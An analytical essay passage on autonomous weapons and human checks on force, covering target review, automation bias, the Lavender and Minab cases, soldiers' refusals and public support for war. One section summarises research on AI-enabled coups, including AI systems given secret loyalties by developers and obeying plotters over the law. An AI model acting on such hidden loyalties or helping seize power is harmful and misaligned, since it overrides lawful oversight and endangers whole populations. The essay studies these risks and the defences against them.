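Autonomous drones add to the harm that nuclear-armed states are likely to do. Since 1945, no government has used a nuclear weapon in war, partly because of the taboo and the fear of retaliation, while both armies in Ukraine use drones every hour. A government can also start with ten drones and increase to 10,000 without crossing an obvious threshold. For the many states that cannot build a nuclear weapon, a large stock of autonomous drones could also raise the maximum possible harm.

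The last objection is that mass killing needs no advanced technology. In September 1941, German units and their auxiliaries shot 33,771 Jews in two days at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes, clubs and guns murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. No drone campaign has killed people at close to either rate. Governments that commit such crimes have usually had enough weapons and had victims within reach, so better weapons might make little difference to them.

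Killing on a large scale with machetes takes many people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates in *The Order of Genocide* (2006) that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide, or about one for every three victims. Neighbours picked out the victims, and men at roadblocks checked identity cards. Autonomous drones would not need 200,000 people willing to kill, though they would still require enough explosives and another way to identify people, such as cameras matched to a government database.

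## People as a limit on force

Most large-scale violence has needed many people, and they have sometimes restrained it. Officers can reject a target, soldiers can refuse to fire, and voters can turn against a war that kills their own troops. Automation may weaken all three limits in different ways. An army could keep its officers but give them too little time to think, and it could replace its soldiers altogether.

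### Judging a target and confirming it

An officer can judge a target by considering whether it is what the software indicates and whether attacking it would be lawful, or only confirm it by checking that the required fields are complete. An officer who judges the target may well reject it. Approving the attack takes the same button press in either case, so both practices can satisfy a rule that a human must approve each attack.

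To judge a target, an officer needs evidence other than the software's recommendation, time to examine it, enough training to understand it, and the freedom to reject the target without damaging their career. The best measure of whether officers are judging targets is how many bad ones they stop, such as how many of the 100 mistakes in a list of 1,000 targets proposed by software.

| Reviewer | Good targets approved | Bad targets approved | Attacks | Share that are mistakes |
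|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Officer who confirms | 891 | 95 | 986 | 9.6% |
| Officer who judges | 891 | 20 | 911 | 2.2% |

An officer who only confirms strikes does almost nothing to limit force. An army could test whether its officers catch errors by adding known mistakes to the queue, much as airports test their staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray screens. The results would be far better evidence of human control than an assurance that a person approves every strike.

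### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also blame the established practice of favouring the automatic settings. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves more trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the warship USS *Vincennes* as an example. In 1988, its crew rejected the ship's computerised identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

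Horowitz and Kahn tested the two tendencies on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times, then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the researchers varied at random whether the advice was right.

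Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Gaining some familiarity with AI therefore seems to make people more willing to follow it, until further familiarity makes them more careful.

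The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so following an adviser of unknown quality may have been sensible. Trained soldiers might behave differently.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser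 as for one still in testing, which is sensible.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The public's figure is based on 1,592 trials, about as many as all the easy rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 1,560), so it seems to include people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

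These results are encouraging for training, but they come from volunteers who looked at one aircraft at a time with no lives at stake. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures could also lead staff to trust a system more than it deserves, causing errors even if no individual was biased. They cite a review which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying quality. Users may therefore be less likely to catch the mistakes that better software still makes.

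### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that helped identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. The main allegations about it come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the magazine +972 for a report in April 2024. According to Fortune (2024), they said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. They said they knew it was only about 90% accurate but spent seconds on each person, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The Conversation quotes one officer who would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and described the role as a "rubber stamp".

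At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking only that each person was male would remove any women among them but leave the male civilians on the list.

The Israeli military denies this account. It told reporters that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reports that the military describes its software as tools for managing intelligence. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that it rejects "outright" the claim that the tools serve a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, citing a later *Washington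 Post* investigation. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept.

Both sides could be partly right, since an army's rules can require an independent check while its officers rush through low-ranking suspects. Records of how long each review took and how often officers said no would help settle the dispute, but Israel has not published them. Kahn and colleagues' explanation would not be entirely reassuring either, because if commanders set the level of certainty, one decision at headquarters could put thousands of people on the list, and the officers reviewing individual names could do little to correct it.

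### How time pressure weakens approval

RUSI suggests that hurried reviews probably result from a combination of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. Pressure and fatigue can lead analysts to confirm targets instead of judging them, even if the rules stay the same.

In the earlier bottleneck example, officers could approve 400 attacks a day. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts have 4,800 minutes between them, or 12 minutes for each target. They have less than five minutes for each if their commander wants 1,000 attacks a day. If comparing old and new satellite images takes ten minutes, they will have to skip that step for most targets and will catch a smaller share of the mistakes, though the army can still truthfully report that a human approved every attack.

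More officers would solve the problem, but they take time to train, and one of the main reasons to use targeting software is to save staff. A government could instead limit how many targets each officer may approve in a day, or require recent evidence for every target. Such rules would make the promise of human approval more meaningful. They would also reduce the number of attacks, so commanders would want to drop the rules in a crisis.

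### The school in Minab

The American strike on the girls' school in Minab is the best-documented recent case of approval failing. The building stood next to a Revolutionary Guard base. The two were part of one compound in 2013, but satellite images from 2016 showed that the school had its own entrance and was fenced off from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database still listed the site as military.

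Early accounts mostly blamed people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who said analysts had missed the changes. The site was probably on Central Command's long-standing target list rather than discovered by AI. Albergotti argued that AI could have prevented the error by comparing images or searching the internet, where the school was easy to find.

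Later reports suggest that there had been warnings. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reported that an analyst had spotted changes at the site years before, but investigators found that the analyst's note was missed and that the relevant systems were not connected. The New Arab, relaying CNN, reported that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence. Two of the sources Cohen quotes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency".

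AI may have made matters worse. Bloomberg reported in October that the Maven targeting software had included the school among its recommended sites for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted the software's recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the report, which also found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, partly because of staff cuts. Retired general David Petraeus thinks a person made the final decision.

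These accounts fit together reasonably well, although they rely heavily on anonymous sources. They suggest that people made the original mistake, the software carried it into a list of recommended targets, and commanders in a hurry skipped the check that might have caught it. If so, Petraeus is probably right that a person decided, but that person was only confirming an earlier judgment. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Crootof blames the institution. She points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan on a medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and on misidentified people in 2021, which killed ten civilians.

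Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This could help only if an alert stops the strike until someone resolves it. Learning from the mistake may be harder. Cohen reported that by early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation had taken its place. Larry Lewis, the former adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

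### Soldiers who refused

Even a government that approves every target needs people to carry out the attacks. Soldiers are most likely to refuse when the targets are their fellow citizens, and three famous cases date from the last years of the Cold War.

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Thousands of police, soldiers and factory militia were ready to stop them, but nobody fired. Mary Elise Sarotte's *The Collapse* (2014) describes how Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party leader, could not get a clear decision from Berlin and told the security forces to hold back. Some militia members had reportedly stayed away, but mass disobedience was not the main reason nobody fired.

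In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to seize the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of Alpha, a KGB commando unit, were unwilling to storm it through the crowd outside, and the attack never took place. Some army units also wavered or changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. Participants later had good reason to exaggerate how firmly they had refused.

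General Xu Qinxian's refusal was clearer but achieved less. In May 1989, he commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units, and refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him for years. His army went to Beijing under other officers and took part in the killings of 3 and 4 June.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) is the main reason not to expect too much from conscience. It follows Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. On 13 July 1942, their commander told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and elderly people of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse any of the older men who felt unable to. About a dozen stepped forward. Browning estimates that 10–20% of the men assigned to the firing squads eventually avoided shooting. The rest killed about 1,500 people that day.

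The men who refused faced no serious punishment, so fear of punishment does not explain why so few did. Browning emphasises the pressure to conform, as men who refused left an unpleasant job to their comrades and looked weak. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, put much more weight on antisemitism. If he is right, soldiers may be more reluctant to kill people they regard as their own, which would fit the cases in Leipzig and Moscow.

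It is hard to measure how often refusal has changed the outcome. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) covers 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. Campaigns were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected, but soldiers may also defect because they can see the government is losing. Counting refusals would also miss some of their influence, since a leader who expects troops to disobey may never give the order.

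Refusal seems to matter most when it spreads quickly or when the government has no replacements. Xu was one general among many, and when a dozen men refused at Józefów, almost 500 others remained. The killers' distress did have some effect on Nazi policy. Officials introduced gas vans partly to make killing easier for the men who had been shooting women and children at close range.

### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

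Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group take over a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, the plotters would need far fewer people. For this to happen, the systems would also have to obey the plotters rather than the law.

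The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could order AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. A developer could build in a secret loyalty that remains after the army adopts the system. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's and use it to plan the coup, find weaknesses in military networks and win over the people they still needed.

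Automation can make soldiers' refusal to fire on a crowd ineffective long before it makes soldiers unnecessary. Suppose plotters need 10,000 troops to hold a capital, but only 2,000 would fire on a crowd. The plotters cannot rely on force. But if drones let each soldier do the work of five, the 2,000 are enough.

One objection is that drones can kill people in a square but are much worse at guarding a ministry, arresting officials or running a power station. Another is that other parts of the army might use their own drones to resist. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) argues that coups are mainly contests over expectations, in which officers join whichever side they think will win. A small automated force could frighten officers into joining the plotters, but it could also convince them that the plotters had too little support.

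For these reasons, an AI-assisted coup is unlikely with today's drones, but the risk would grow if a state automated much of its army and put it under one chain of command. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, designing them to obey the law and preventing any one person from controlling them all. Under the White House's June 2026 order, no company may disable or secretly alter a military AI system. This helps against a disloyal developer, but it also removes a company's power to stop a disloyal president.

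### Casualties and public support

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who have to bear the burdens of war will hesitate before starting one. If machines replace soldiers, one of the main burdens becomes lighter. John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam dropped by about 15 percentage points each time US casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, a president loses as much support when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so sparing the first few hundred soldiers could make a large political difference.

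James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether drones make force more popular in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). They gave Americans descriptions of military operations that differed in weapons and purpose. People were generally more willing to support drone strikes than operations that put ground troops at risk, though the difference depended on the mission. The experiments measured reactions to hypothetical operations, so they do not show that a president would start a war because drones were available.

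Lower risk to troops can also weaken a legal check. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that it could continue its air campaign in Libya beyond 60 days without Congress's approval, because the operation did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little risk of casualties. Many members of Congress disagreed, but the campaign continued.

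Other evidence suggests that casualties are a weaker limit than Kant hoped. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler's *Paying the Human Costs of War* (2009) found that Americans will tolerate losses if they expect to win. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses, and its government faces little pressure from voters. Where voters do have influence, they evidently care about consequences of war other than soldiers' deaths. The American campaign against Iran avoided a ground invasion, yet O'Connor reports that public support has kept falling sharply. O'Connor also reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance acknowledged the war had probably contributed to their party's election defeats in November.

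Uncrewed weapons may keep some conflicts from escalating. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that players in war games retaliated less for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. But governments are more willing to send a drone into danger, so there may be more incidents even if each is less likely to escalate.

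Fear of casualties can make a war crueller, too. Downes found that governments desperate to reduce their own losses were more likely to attack civilians. A state that could send machines into a defended city might have less reason to bomb or starve it. Automation could therefore make wars easier to start but also remove one motive for atrocities.

### The case that machines would behave better

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait for clear evidence that someone is hostile before firing. It does not panic, seek revenge, rape or loot. It can also record what happens, which would make it harder for a unit to cover up a crime.

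Arkin had evidence that human soldiers set a low standard. In 2006, US Army researchers surveyed soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

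The My Lai massacre in Vietnam offers evidence both for and against replacing soldiers with robots. In March 1968, American soldiers, angry and frightened after losing comrades to mines and booby traps, killed several hundred villagers. Robots would not have felt that anger. But Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the killing, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. A robot programmed to obey the officers on the ground would not have intervened.

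Whether machines would be safer than soldiers depends largely on who initiates the crime. Well-designed machines could reduce crimes that soldiers commit against orders, such as looting and revenge killings. They would be more dangerous than soldiers when the government orders the crime, because they would carry out the order unless someone had programmed them to refuse and the government could not change the program. Soldiers have also obeyed such orders, which is how most of the victims at Józefów and Babyn Yar died.

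Similarly, a drone's log could prove that an attack was unlawful, but the drone's owner may keep it secret. After the strike on Minab, investigators interviewed the service members involved, and Cohen's sources say Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned. A soldier who has witnessed a crime, however, can go to a journalist or a court without the army's permission.
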